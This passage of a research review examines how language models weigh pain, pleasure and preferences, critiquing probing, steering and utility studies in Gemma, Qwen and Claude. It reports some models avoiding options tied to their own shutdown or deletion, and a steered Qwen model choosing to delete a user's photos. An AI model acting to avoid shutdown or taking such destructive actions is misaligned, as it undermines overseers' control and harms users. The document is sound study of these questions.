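The first three models accept mild pain for an extra point and refuse severe pain. Keeling and colleagues call this a trade-off when most picks switch at some intensity. To find the switch point, they fitted the curve

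p(3) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × intensity)))

which reaches 50% at an intensity of −a/b. The same curve turns a logit margin into a probability, so *b* estimates how far the margin for 3 moves with each step in intensity. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pain, *b* is −2.79, so each extra point of pain divides the odds of picking 3 by about 16.

Four of the nine models made at least one trade-off, but only Cohere's Command R+ made one for both pain and pleasure on both scales. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the slightest pain and almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training leads these models to avoid pain, and that helpfulness training, which favours the user's stated goal, leads them to keep their points rather than seek pleasure. Seven of the nine models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure, although either choice meant giving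 up one point.

The models sometimes avoided milder pain more than stronger pain. GPT-4o avoided "extremely mild" pain in 90% of runs but "very mild" pain in only 78%, perhaps because "extremely" sounds severe. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but picked 3 again when the pain was "excruciating".

A significant effect of intensity doesn't always mean that a model favors the reward. Claude 3 Opus picked 3 less often as the stated intensity of pleasure rose, which Keeling and colleagues count as sensitivity to pleasure. But 20 of the 22 times it didn't pick 3, it picked 1, which brings no pleasure and earns two fewer points than 3.

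The sceptic's objection to the glubbing study, that details in a prompt act as hints, also applies here. The sentence about pain begins with "However", which reads like a warning. Such hints could explain why a model avoids 3 at every intensity, but not why Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks 3 at an intensity of 2 and avoids it at 4, because only the number has changed. The model must be using the stated intensity somehow, though it may only be imitating how people weigh pain, a possibility Keeling and colleagues leave open.

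Like the slot-machine game, this one has no typical option, so the results aren't value bias in the strict sense. But they do show models switching away from the option the user asked for when the prompt attaches something bad to it.

### Other penalties and prices

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) repeated the game with eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They replaced pain with penalties that could apply to an AI system, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, and pleasure with free time. They also added an intensity of zero, which keeps the warning but removes the penalty.

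Intensity had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of a model and a penalty or reward. Only five combinations met the paper's standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off. Five is probably an undercount, because the standard requires that picks never reverse direction from one intensity to the next, and chance variation among 50 runs can easily cause a small reversal.

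Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 when the stated level of deletion was zero and avoided it at every level from 1 up. It was evidently responding to the warning's content, rather than avoiding any digit that came with a warning.

Models also differ widely in how much money they require to accept pain. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) applied the switch-point method to money and found that most models accepted pain at half the tolerance threshold in exchange for €1 to €5. GPT-4o required almost €150, and Mixtral did not accept it for any amount. *AI Wellbeing*, a later behavioural study, found that several independent measures of what models treat as good or bad for them agree more closely in larger models. The patchy results from 2024 may therefore understate how consistent current models are.

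### Gemma's choices in the game

To find out how a network produces such a choice, Bianco and Shiller studied Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned Google model with 9 billion parameters. They first had it play the game:

| Prompt | Picks 2 | Picks 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No feelings mentioned | 0% | 100% |
| Pain, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain, as a phrase | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
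| Pleasure, as a phrase | 0.3% | 99.3% |

Gemma avoided pain at almost every intensity, so it did not trade points against pain. If its network represents the pain's intensity, that representation has little effect on the choice between 2 and 3.

The table also complicates any search for a signal that separates pain from pleasure. Stating either one as a number led Gemma to pick 2, for opposite reasons, so such a signal doesn't separate picks of 2 from picks of 3, at least for these prompts.

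### Probes and a puzzling baseline

Bianco and Shiller trained probes to distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts using the activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested the residual stream before and after each layer, and the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP. In all four places, a probe separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly starting in the first or second layer, scoring 1.00 where chance is 0.5.

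The last token is the same in every prompt, so it holds no information about pain until attention copies some in from earlier words. The perfect score shows that this copying happens almost immediately. The probe could reach that score using only the word "pain" or "pleasure", or the digit in the clause, which is always 3 for pain and 2 for pleasure, so the score doesn't show that the network represents anything about good and bad.

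A perfect score was also nearly guaranteed, because the templates yield only 36 different prompts, each activation contains 3,584 numbers, and the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts they fitted them to. When each activation has far more numbers than there are prompts, a linear probe can usually separate any two groups of prompts, even groups chosen at random.

Bianco and Shiller compared the probes with a word-count baseline, a classifier that uses only the counts of words and neighbouring word pairs in the prompt. It scored 0.26, which is worse than chance but becomes 0.74 if its answers are reversed. They treat 0.74 as a sign that words explain much, but not all, of the separation.

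The baseline's below-chance score makes little sense, however. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and no pleasure prompt does, so counting words should separate them perfectly. The score suggests an error, or that the baseline and the probes were tested differently. A working baseline would presumably also score 1.00, leaving the probes with no advantage.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) make a better comparison, matching sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, ordinary bodily sensations and other things that people might confuse with pain. They derived a pain direction in 25 models, including Gemma-2-9B. On held-out sentences from the more natural set, this direction scored between 0.91 and 1.00, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 for averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order. Networks seem to represent pain beyond the choice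 of words, though the words alone account for much of the score.

Bianco and Shiller's probes for intensity are more informative than those for pain against pleasure, because they didn't all reach the maximum. For intensities stated as numbers, the table shows the largest share of the variation that a probe accounted for at the last token:

| Where the probe read | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
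| Residual stream | 65% | 64% |
| Attention output | 80% | 83% |
| MLP output | 70% | 81% |

A signal may be easier to read from the attention and MLP outputs because the residual stream also holds everything from earlier layers. But these probes were also scored on the same prompts used to fit them, and they may detect the number in the sentence, such as 7, rather than how much something hurts.

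Bianco and Shiller examined the last five tokens and found a correlation of about 0.985 between the pleasure-minus-pain direction and the logit for one of the digits. The correlation peaked at the second-to-last token, which is often the "3" in the closing words "1, 2, or 3". They suggest that the network compares the options there. But they used few prompts, built from two templates, so any difference between the templates could produce a high correlation.

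### Steering towards 2

For steering, Bianco and Shiller scaled the pleasure-minus-pain direction, a difference between average activations, to length 1 and added it to the last token at strengths from −200 to 200. Their measure was the margin of "2" over "3", which was 1.25 without steering:

| Where they steered | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |
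| Attention output of layer 14 | +2.00 | −2.19 |

Steering at the attention output changes the preference for 2 over 3 from 78% to 96% at one extreme and 28% at the other.

It is less clear whether the shift has the right sign. Adding pleasure on a pleasure prompt might well make 2 more attractive, but pushing away from pain on a pain prompt should make the model less likely to avoid 3, which would lower the margin. Bianco and Shiller describe the rise in the margin as expected, but the digit in the clause explains it at least as well. Their direction also subtracts a prompt that mentions 3 from one that mentions 2, so adding it could favour 2 without any role for pleasure. Attaching pain to 2 in half the prompts would separate the two explanations.

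The study has no comparison with random directions, and a rough calculation shows why it needs one. Steering along the difference between the output directions for "2" and "3", which Bianco and Shiller did to check their apparatus, moved the margin by about 0.41 per unit of strength. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by 1/√3584, or 0.017. At strength 200, that overlap alone would shift the margin by

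200 × 0.017 × 0.41 = 1.4

The real figure could differ, because a large push also disturbs the rest of the network. But shifts of 0.9 to 2.2 are about what arbitrary directions might produce. The effect also reversed at layer 13, where pushing towards pleasure lowered the margin by 0.69. Bianco and Shiller think the network may re-express the signal from layer to layer, but accidental overlap could also produce a reversal.

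Steering had a visible effect only at large strengths. Between −2 and 2, the margin at layer 15 didn't change. Rounding could explain this, because nearly all the reported margins are multiples of 1/16, or 0.0625. If the effect were proportional to strength, a strength of 2 would change the margin by only about 0.01, too little to show after rounding. The study therefore can't show whether small strengths have an effect. The concern about unnatural states remains, since Bianco and Shiller didn't scale their strengths to the normal variation in activations, as they recommend for future work.

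Their baseline margin of 1.25 also fits poorly with Gemma's behaviour. At that margin, Gemma would pick 3 over 2 about 22% of the time, or roughly 110 times in the 498 valid runs with pain stated as a number, but it never did. The researchers may have measured the margin at the full stop that ends the instructions, without the markers that normally open a chat model's reply. They remark that the second-to-last token is often a "3", which suggests this. If so, the choice they steered was close to the one in the game, but not the same.

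Steering also did not make Gemma much more likely to answer "2" overall. At layer 15, steering strength had a correlation of 0.94 with the preference for 2 over 3, but only 0.20 with the probability of "2" among all tokens. For one attention head in layer 14, the correlation with the probability of "2" among all tokens was negative.

### Patching and ablation

Bianco and Shiller next replaced the last token's whole state after layer 15 with the average state over pleasure prompts or over pain prompts. The margin stayed at exactly 1.25. Removing only the component along the pleasure-minus-pain direction lowered the margin to 1.125, which reduces the preference for 2 from 78% to about 75%.

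Pain may still affect the choice despite these results. The two kinds of prompt seem to have had the same margin to begin with, so there was no difference to transfer by swapping their states. Later layers can also attend to the word "pain" in the prompt again and restore whatever the researchers removed, and 26 of Gemma's 42 layers come after layer 15.

Patching the attention heads of layer 14 gave the following differences between the margins for pleasure and pain:

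| Heads patched | Difference in margin |
|---|---|
| Head 0 or head 1 alone | 0 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.063 |
| Head 3 alone | 0.063 |
| Heads 1 to 3 together | 0 |
| All 16 heads | 0.188 |

Bianco and Shiller conclude that the effect is spread over several heads, most clearly heads 2 and 3. But software often stores logits in a 16-bit format whose smallest step between 8 and 16 is 1/16, or about 0.063, so a tiny change can shift the stored value by that much. Heads 2 and 3 also had no effect when patched together with head 1, which had none by itself. Rounding explains this more easily than two heads that have an effect only when patched separately.

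The largest figure, 0.188, is only three steps. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that they estimated several of these effects on few prompts and without margins of error. The steering results at individual sites come from 38 measurements over 19 strengths, which suggests two prompts per strength.

### Layers left out

To keep the work manageable, Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. The attention output they call "late" is at layer 14, about a third of the way through the network. With 27 layers above it, it can't be bringing in the information about pain just before the network produces its answer, as they describe. The layers that turn this information into a choice may be among those they skipped. In the *Little Alchemy 2* study, a search that stopped this early would have missed the best match for empowerment.

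### Is the signal used?

Gemma's network clearly carries information at the last token about whether the prompt mentions pain or pleasure, and probably about the stated intensity. Gemma also uses something in the sentence about pain, because adding that sentence changes its pick from 3 to 2 in nearly every run. The experiments don't establish how it does this. It could be using an evaluative representation of how bad option 3 has become, or following a learned rule to avoid any option described as painful.

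Patching between the prompt without feelings and a pain prompt would be more informative, since Gemma picks 3 on the first and 2 on the second. If the patched location carries the information that changes the pick, copying in the state from the pain prompt should move the pick to 2. Attaching a pleasant clause to 3, matched in wording and length, would help separate the effect of pain's badness from the effect of having any warning at all.

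Tagliabue and colleagues steered a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B along its pain direction and let it choose between a button that deletes the user's photos and a switch that does nothing. It chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% under random directions and never without steering. They also asked the steered model which option would be better to pick and which would be worse, in this choice and three similar ones. On 52% of prompts, it gave the harmful option as the answer to both questions. Steering can evidently control which option a model picks without making the model rate that option as better.

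The same direction also became active without steering in conversations where a user insulted or dismissed the model. In those unsteered conversations, the model chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 choices. Deleting someone's photos is an extreme option, so the direction might still affect milder choices.

Later experiments give stronger evidence that models use valence representations when choosing. Some steer at the tokens of the options in a larger Gemma model. Others, including those in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), steer with valence directions built from passages about feelings.

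## Choosing between two tasks in Gemma-3-27B

Bianco and Shiller steered Gemma-2-9B at the last token of the prompt, and the effects were about as large as steering in an arbitrary direction might produce. A later team steered the larger and newer Gemma-3-27B at the words describing each option, and could make the model pick either one almost at will. The options were ordinary chatbot tasks, such as solving an equation or writing a story. This evidence is about the network's internals and choices between listed options, not about sampling.

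### Turning choices into utilities

To look for a signal of how much a model favours a task, researchers first need a score for each task. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) worked out such scores in 23 models for 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They described two outcomes in each prompt, asked the model which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel any constant bias towards the first or second option.

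They assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome is higher at the time. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Equal means give 50%. Software then searches for the means and variances that make the observed choices most likely.

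Suppose three tasks have mean utilities of 1.0 (write a story), 0.4 (fix some code) and −1.2 (write a spam email), each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and the formula predicts:

| Choice | Difference in utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Story over code | 0.6 | 73% |
| Code over spam | 1.6 | 95% |
| Story over spam | 2.2 | 99% |

If the model picked the story over the spam only 60% of the time, no utilities could reproduce all three percentages. A good fit therefore means the choices are consistent with one ranking. Only differences between utilities matter, so adding 5 to every utility wouldn't change the predicted choices, and spam's utility of −1.2 doesn't mean the model dislikes spam in any absolute sense.

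Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked about pairs with similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

A model can choose consistently and still be indifferent. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Averaging over both orders of the options reveals indifference if an indifferent model always answers "A", but not if it settles on one outcome for some trivial reason.

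A utility also need not motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94% of new choices. They then promised to fund an outcome if the model's essay, translation or other work won a competition. Work done for a favoured outcome beat work done for an unfavoured one in only 51.2% of comparisons. The models could have done better work, since work done after they were simply urged to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. A utility summarises choices in one kind of question and may not apply elsewhere.

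Mazeika and colleagues also ran one outcome at a time through a model and trained linear probes to predict the outcome's utility from the activations. The probes grew more accurate with depth and model size, until they predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities. But a probe could do this just by detecting what each outcome is about, for example by telling gifts from asteroid impacts when the model ranks gifts high and asteroid impacts low.

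### A probe for favoured tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to separate these two possibilities. A network could represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. Only the second would be an evaluative representation. (The paper calls the first kind "descriptive", a sense unrelated to how common an option is.)

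The researchers collected 6,000 tasks from five sources, including real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. They told the model to "choose one and complete it", according to an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The model therefore had to do the task it picked, whereas Mazeika's outcomes were hypothetical. In the earlier report, Gemma favoured maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests. Utilities from three repeat measurements correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

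To train the probe, the researchers showed the model each task alone, so the probe could not have learned to detect a choice in progress. In Gemma, they recorded the residual stream at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. In Alibaba's larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, they used a slightly later token.

The researchers trained the probes on 5,000 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others, whose utilities came from a separate set of choices. The predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When one topic was left out of training and used for testing, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. This suggests that the probes learned more than which topics are popular, such as maths, because that alone would not let them predict well on a new topic.

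For comparison, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on vectors from an 8-billion-parameter text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a vector that captures its meaning. The probes on Gemma and Qwen did better than the encoder probe, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training.

The choice of encoder matters a lot. The earlier report used a tiny one, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics, against 0.82 for Gemma. A later test, run after a reader objected, used the 8-billion-parameter encoder, which came close to the 0.63 that a probe on Gemma's base model reached. Evidently, a model that represents task descriptions well can be used to predict many of Gemma's preferences even if it doesn't share them. The base model's 0.63 may also reflect how well it represents the descriptions, so it is weak evidence that Gemma had evaluative representations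 before instruction tuning.

Gilg and colleagues therefore set three conditions for an evaluative representation. Its reading for a given task should change when the model's preferences change. It should mean the same thing across very different contexts. Changing it should also change the model's choices.

### Making the model like cheese

The researchers changed the model's preferences in the simplest way, by adding sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. For each task, they measured how much the model's rate of picking it changed and how much the probe's score changed. For tasks about the subject named in the added sentence, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

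That result might only mean that the word "adore" makes nearby mentions of cheese look positive. A harder version put two preferences in conflict, for instance by giving a maths problem about cheese to a model that loved maths and found cheese tedious. The correlation was still 0.88.

In the subtlest version of the experiment, two ten-sentence biographies differed in only one sentence, such as whether the character was fascinated or bored by talks on AI. The task matching that sentence gained more in probe score than any of the other 49 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Both versions of the sentence mention the talks, so a shared topic can't explain the gain. The tone of the sentence still could, because it changes along with the preference.

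### An evil persona

The best test of changed preferences used a prompt that told the model to play a persona, "Damien Kross", who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless request on the same topic. They filled the model's turn with a reply that carried out the request and read the probe at the end of that reply, at layer 32 of 62.

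The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

| Probe on | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With no persona, both probes scored the harmful requests lower. Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe scored them higher, while the encoder's still scored them lower, although the encoder received the same persona text. A prompt that told the model to lie did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so the encoder can respond to such instructions. Not every unusual persona reverses Gemma's scores. Aura, a persona that claims to have subjective experience, only narrowed the gap.

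This is good evidence that the probe measures more than content, but the flip occurred in only one of four settings. At the end of the user's message, where the researchers had trained Gemma's probe, the gap shrank but stayed negative. In Qwen it stayed negative at both positions. The encoder's gap also narrowed by 2.2 points, so part of the 5.7-point change in Gemma may come from features of the text that any good reader would detect.

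### True and good

If the direction represents something as general as "good", it should also respond to things that aren't tasks. Gilg and colleagues tested it on 1,000 everyday factual claims, half true and half false. True claims scored higher by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen true claim outscores a false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. When the prompt cast Gemma as a compulsive liar, false claims scored higher by almost as much.

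The text encoder told true from false about as well as the probe did, so this result is weaker evidence about evaluation than the evil persona result. It is still consistent with other work. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose 175 statements, such as one in favour of legal abortion, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, projections onto this direction correlated at 0.995 with projections onto a separate direction for whether simple claims about the alphabet are true.

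Such a direction could represent goodness, including truth, or agreement, a kind of "yes" that covers both goodness and truth. Lu and colleagues favour a mixture and call it the Valence-Assent Axis. Steering along it shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so it doesn't affect arbitrary choices. However, the comparison with arbitrary words can't separate "good" from "yes", and the same doubt applies to the true claims in Gemma.

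### Steering one task up and the other down

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it at layer 23 to every token of one task in a pair and subtracted it from every token of the other. They measured strength as a percentage of the activations' average length. At +6%, Gemma chose the task the direction was added to about 99% of the time, and at −6%, about 1%. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The effect was just as large when one task was harmful and the other wasn't.

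These results are far stronger than those from the pain and pleasure game. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found no such effect when they used their value direction to steer an option's tokens in the user's list. Expected success and liking for an option therefore seem to be separate signals, though the two studies used different models.

When Gilg and colleagues steered only one task, the swing was about half as large. With two harmless tasks, pushing one down worked well, but pushing one up had little effect. They suggest that Gemma already assigns a high value to most harmless tasks, which leaves little room to raise it. Results with the evil persona support this explanation. That persona doesn't favor harmless tasks to begin with, and pushing one up made the model pick it more often.

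The exact figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose layer 23 after trying many layers on 50 pairs, and 38 of the 150 pairs in the main test shared a task with those 50. They also set the limit at 6% after seeing the main results. These choices can't explain a swing of 98 percentage points, but a new test might give a smaller one.

The strongest pushes may also move activations outside their normal range. Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, so an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1.4% of its length. A push of 6% would be within the normal range only if the activations vary much more along this direction than along most others.

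### Removing the direction

When the researchers removed the direction from every token, Gemma still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. Its choices evidently don't depend on this direction alone.

Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% unchanged. This is odd because a random direction should carry little information. One possible reason is that networks often have a few dimensions with very large activations. A random direction overlaps slightly with these, and removing even a small part of them could disturb the whole computation.

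The network probably represents the same preferences in other ways too. After removing the direction from the recorded activations, Gilg and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left. It predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but failed on topics left out of training. They also found a second direction that tracked the preferences of various personas about as well as the first. They claim only that the original direction exists, not that it is unique, though it seems to be the most general of several.

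### Where the choice happens

Three methods give different answers about which layers matter:

| Method | Layers where it works |
|---|---|
| Steering at the words of the tasks | 17 to 26, best at 23 |
| Replacing the state at the end-of-turn token | 25 to 34 |
| Reading utilities with a probe | correlation of about 0.6 by layer 2, highest from 26 to 35, still high near the end |

The probe generalises best at layer 32, where steering the tasks' words does little. The most likely explanation is that the network evaluates each task at that task's words, in the layers up to about 26, and attention then carries the result to the end-of-turn token. After that, steering the words has little effect, but a probe can still read the result at the end-of-turn token. This would also explain why steering in the earlier report, with a direction from layer 31, shifted choices by only about 17%, even among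 pairs where Gemma was undecided. The layer where a signal is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where it influences the choice, and Bianco and Shiller's search of the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B may have stopped just before the useful ones.

The second row comes from patching. Gilg and colleagues ran pairs of tasks in both orders, saved the state at the end-of-turn token from one order and pasted it into the run with the other order. Pasting at all layers reversed the model's pick in 57% of cases. Pasting at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed the pick more than half the time from layers 28 to 34, and stopped working at layer 35.

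To find out what this token stores, the researchers varied the prompt that received the pasted state, using a smaller set of prompts:

| Prompt that received the state | Picks reversed |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks in the other order | 84% |
| Same, but labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the token stores both the position of the chosen task and its identity. It must store position, because the state still has some effect when neither of the original tasks is present. The evidence for identity is less clear. If Gemma prefers the story in both orders, a stored "pick the story" would leave its pick unchanged, and only a stored "pick the second one" would reverse it. Identity could therefore reverse the pick only in pairs where Gemma's pick depends on the order. The drop to 31% may instead mean that a stored position works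 poorly among unfamiliar tasks.

Each layer has its own probe, and so its own direction. The steering used the probe from layer 23, and the persona results used the one from layer 32. The directions agree closely from about layer 26 onward, while those from the earliest layers are nearly perpendicular to the later ones. Layer 23 falls between the two groups, so a family of related vectors passed the three tests, rather than a single vector.

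### A failure to steer Qwen

The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, yet steering Qwen changed its choices by at most 6 percentage points across six layers. Much larger pushes at one of those layers didn't make steering more effective. Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and that steering is known to work less well on such models.

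The Qwen experiment may also have missed the right layers. In Gemma, steering works from layer 17 to layer 26, which is 27% to 42% of the way through the network. The Qwen experiment tested layers at 25%, 50% and deeper, so none fell within that range. It also used only ten pairs of tasks, so it is still unclear whether Qwen's choices depend on the signal.

Results from one model often don't hold in another. Directions built from emotions also predict what some models prefer. Berg and Kaiser's valence direction worked in five of seven models, but they found no robust effect of the hidden state in Gemma-3-27B.

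### The same direction under other personas

The evil persona raises the question of whether each persona has its own mechanism for preferences. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for six personas and for Gemma with no persona, which they call the Assistant. They then used the probe trained on the Assistant to predict each persona's utilities from activations recorded under that persona.

If the probe always predicted the Assistant's utilities, its predictions would correlate with a persona's utilities only as well as the Assistant's own utilities do. For the evil persona, that correlation is −0.15, because it tends to like what the Assistant dislikes, but the probe's predictions correlated with its utilities at +0.24. Probes were trained on each of the seven personas in turn and tested on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the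 test persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did.

The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The average correlation across the 42 combinations was about 0.44, or 19% of the variation. In the 30 combinations that exclude the Assistant, the probe's predictions correlated more with the preferences of the persona it was trained on (0.67) than with those of the persona it was meant to predict (0.43).

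The result for the evil character, Damien Kross, also depends on the set-up. In the earlier report, a probe trained on the Assistant had a correlation of −0.16 with his preferences. That probe used a slightly different token and more tasks. The result needs replication because its sign changed between the two set-ups.

Steering gave more uniform results. The Assistant's direction controlled the choices of all six personas, moving the chance of picking the steered task from about 5% to 95% on average.

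Results were mixed for personas created by further training rather than prompting. In Llama 3.1 8B, an Assistant probe outperformed the comparison for all 11 trained characters. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes transferred poorly between the ordinary and sadistic versions (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Larger models may keep different characters' preferences more separate, or this kind of training may encode preferences differently.

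### Liking, obeying or noticing

The direction might track how well something fits the prompt's instructions rather than how the model evaluates it. Harmful tasks fit the evil persona, so they would score higher under that persona even if the model's evaluation of them hadn't changed. Answers to open questions seem to support this interpretation. Steering towards higher preference made the evil persona's answers more evil but not the Assistant's, as though it strengthened whatever role the model was playing.

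The steered choices are evidence against this reading. When the researchers steered a harmless task up and a harmful one down, the evil persona picked the harmless one, against its instructions. If steering simply made the model more obedient, it should have favoured the harmful task, whichever one they steered. Moving the persona's description to an earlier message made little difference. The trained characters in Llama had no persona prompt. And the instruction "love maths, hate cheese" doesn't specify what to do with a maths problem about cheese.

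The probe's scores change even when the task stays the same, so task content alone can't fully explain them either. Content does contribute, as the encoder's success shows, and the probe's direction depends on the mix of tasks used in training. When the researchers retrained the probe without the source of simple instructions, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original (1 would mean identical directions).

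Salience is a harder alternative explanation to dismiss. A commenter on the earlier report suggested that the direction might mark a passage as likely to be the focus of the answer. The author replied that the probe used only activations from single tasks, with no choice to make. But each of those tasks was a request, so its activations could still reflect how readily the model would take it up. In the choice experiment, the model has to choose a task and complete it, so anything that draws it towards one task would look like a preference. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule this out.

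One result in the earlier report fits the salience account. When Gemma rated single tasks instead of choosing between two, steering the tasks' words did not noticeably change the ratings. If steering had made those words represent a better task, the ratings should have risen. However, that experiment used the direction from layer 31, which hardly changed choices either, so it needs repeating at layer 23.

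A sharper test would be to ask the model which of the two tasks it would rather drop. If the direction represents liking, steering a task up should make the model keep it. If it represents salience, steering a task up should make the model name that task more often, even as the one to drop. Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar check on their pain direction by asking about both the better and the worse option.

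### From picking a task to sampling a number

As in the slot-machine game, this choice has no typical option from which to measure alpha. The prompt also lets Gemma choose, so it is expected to follow its preference. The study shows that a network can carry a signal that controls which of two listed options it chooses, but it does not show that the same signal affects the numbers the network samples.

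Mazeika and colleagues came a little closer to an open range of options by asking questions that listed none, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still choosing what to save. Testing for value bias would mean asking a model to name any painting in the museum, then checking whether high-utility paintings come up more often than their fame explains.

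Researchers could use the preference direction in the same way, steering along it at the words "watches television" while the model gives a sample in one conversation and an average in another. If the sample changed and the average did not, the signal behind Gemma's choice of tasks would be a serious candidate for the source of value bias in sampling.

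## Choices moved by emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OLMo-2

The direction that controlled Gemma's choice of tasks came from Gemma's own choices, so it could capture anything that makes the model more likely to choose an option, including salience. Two studies from 2026 instead built directions from text about feelings and tested whether they change what a model chooses. Both studies examine network internals using choices between two listed options, so they don't provide evidence about sampling. Neither study treats its results as evidence that a model feels anything.

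### Emotion vectors from stories

The first study comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 stories in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is a difference between averages:

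emotion vector = average over that emotion's stories − average over all emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and removed those directions from the vectors.

To check whether these vectors detect more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers used prompts that differ only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol a user has just taken. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" reading goes up and the "calm" reading goes down. The direction along which the 171 vectors vary most resembles valence. Across 45 emotions from an earlier study, it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

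### Sixty-four activities

To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful and engaging to misaligned and unsafe. In each prompt, they asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, (A) or (B), and began its answer with an open bracket so that the next token would be a letter. They presented every pair in both orders, giving 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs.

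The researchers compared the logits for the two letters and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that one option beats another is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A difference in Elo scores converts to a choice probability on the same curve as a logit margin, with 400 points equal to a margin of about 2.3. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model would therefore choose formatting data into tables over helping with the fraud about 99% of the time.

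In separate prompts, the researchers asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion vector was at the words describing the activity. The activities' Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

Correlations like these could arise from the content of the activities alone. Three of the eight categories contain aversive, misaligned or unsafe activities, and a vector that only detected fraud and cruelty would separate them from the rest. A text encoder similarly predicted many of Gemma's preferences from content.

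The steering experiment is better evidence. The researchers split the activities in half, added an emotion vector only at the words of the activities in one half, and ran all the pairs again. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the shift closely followed the earlier correlation (r = 0.85). All 35 vectors had the same strength, so a general disturbance can't explain why some raised the ratings and others lowered them.

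### What 212 points amount to

If two activities start with equal ratings and steering changes only one of those ratings, a gain of 212 points raises the steered activity's chance of being chosen over the other from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 points lowers it from 50% to 15%.

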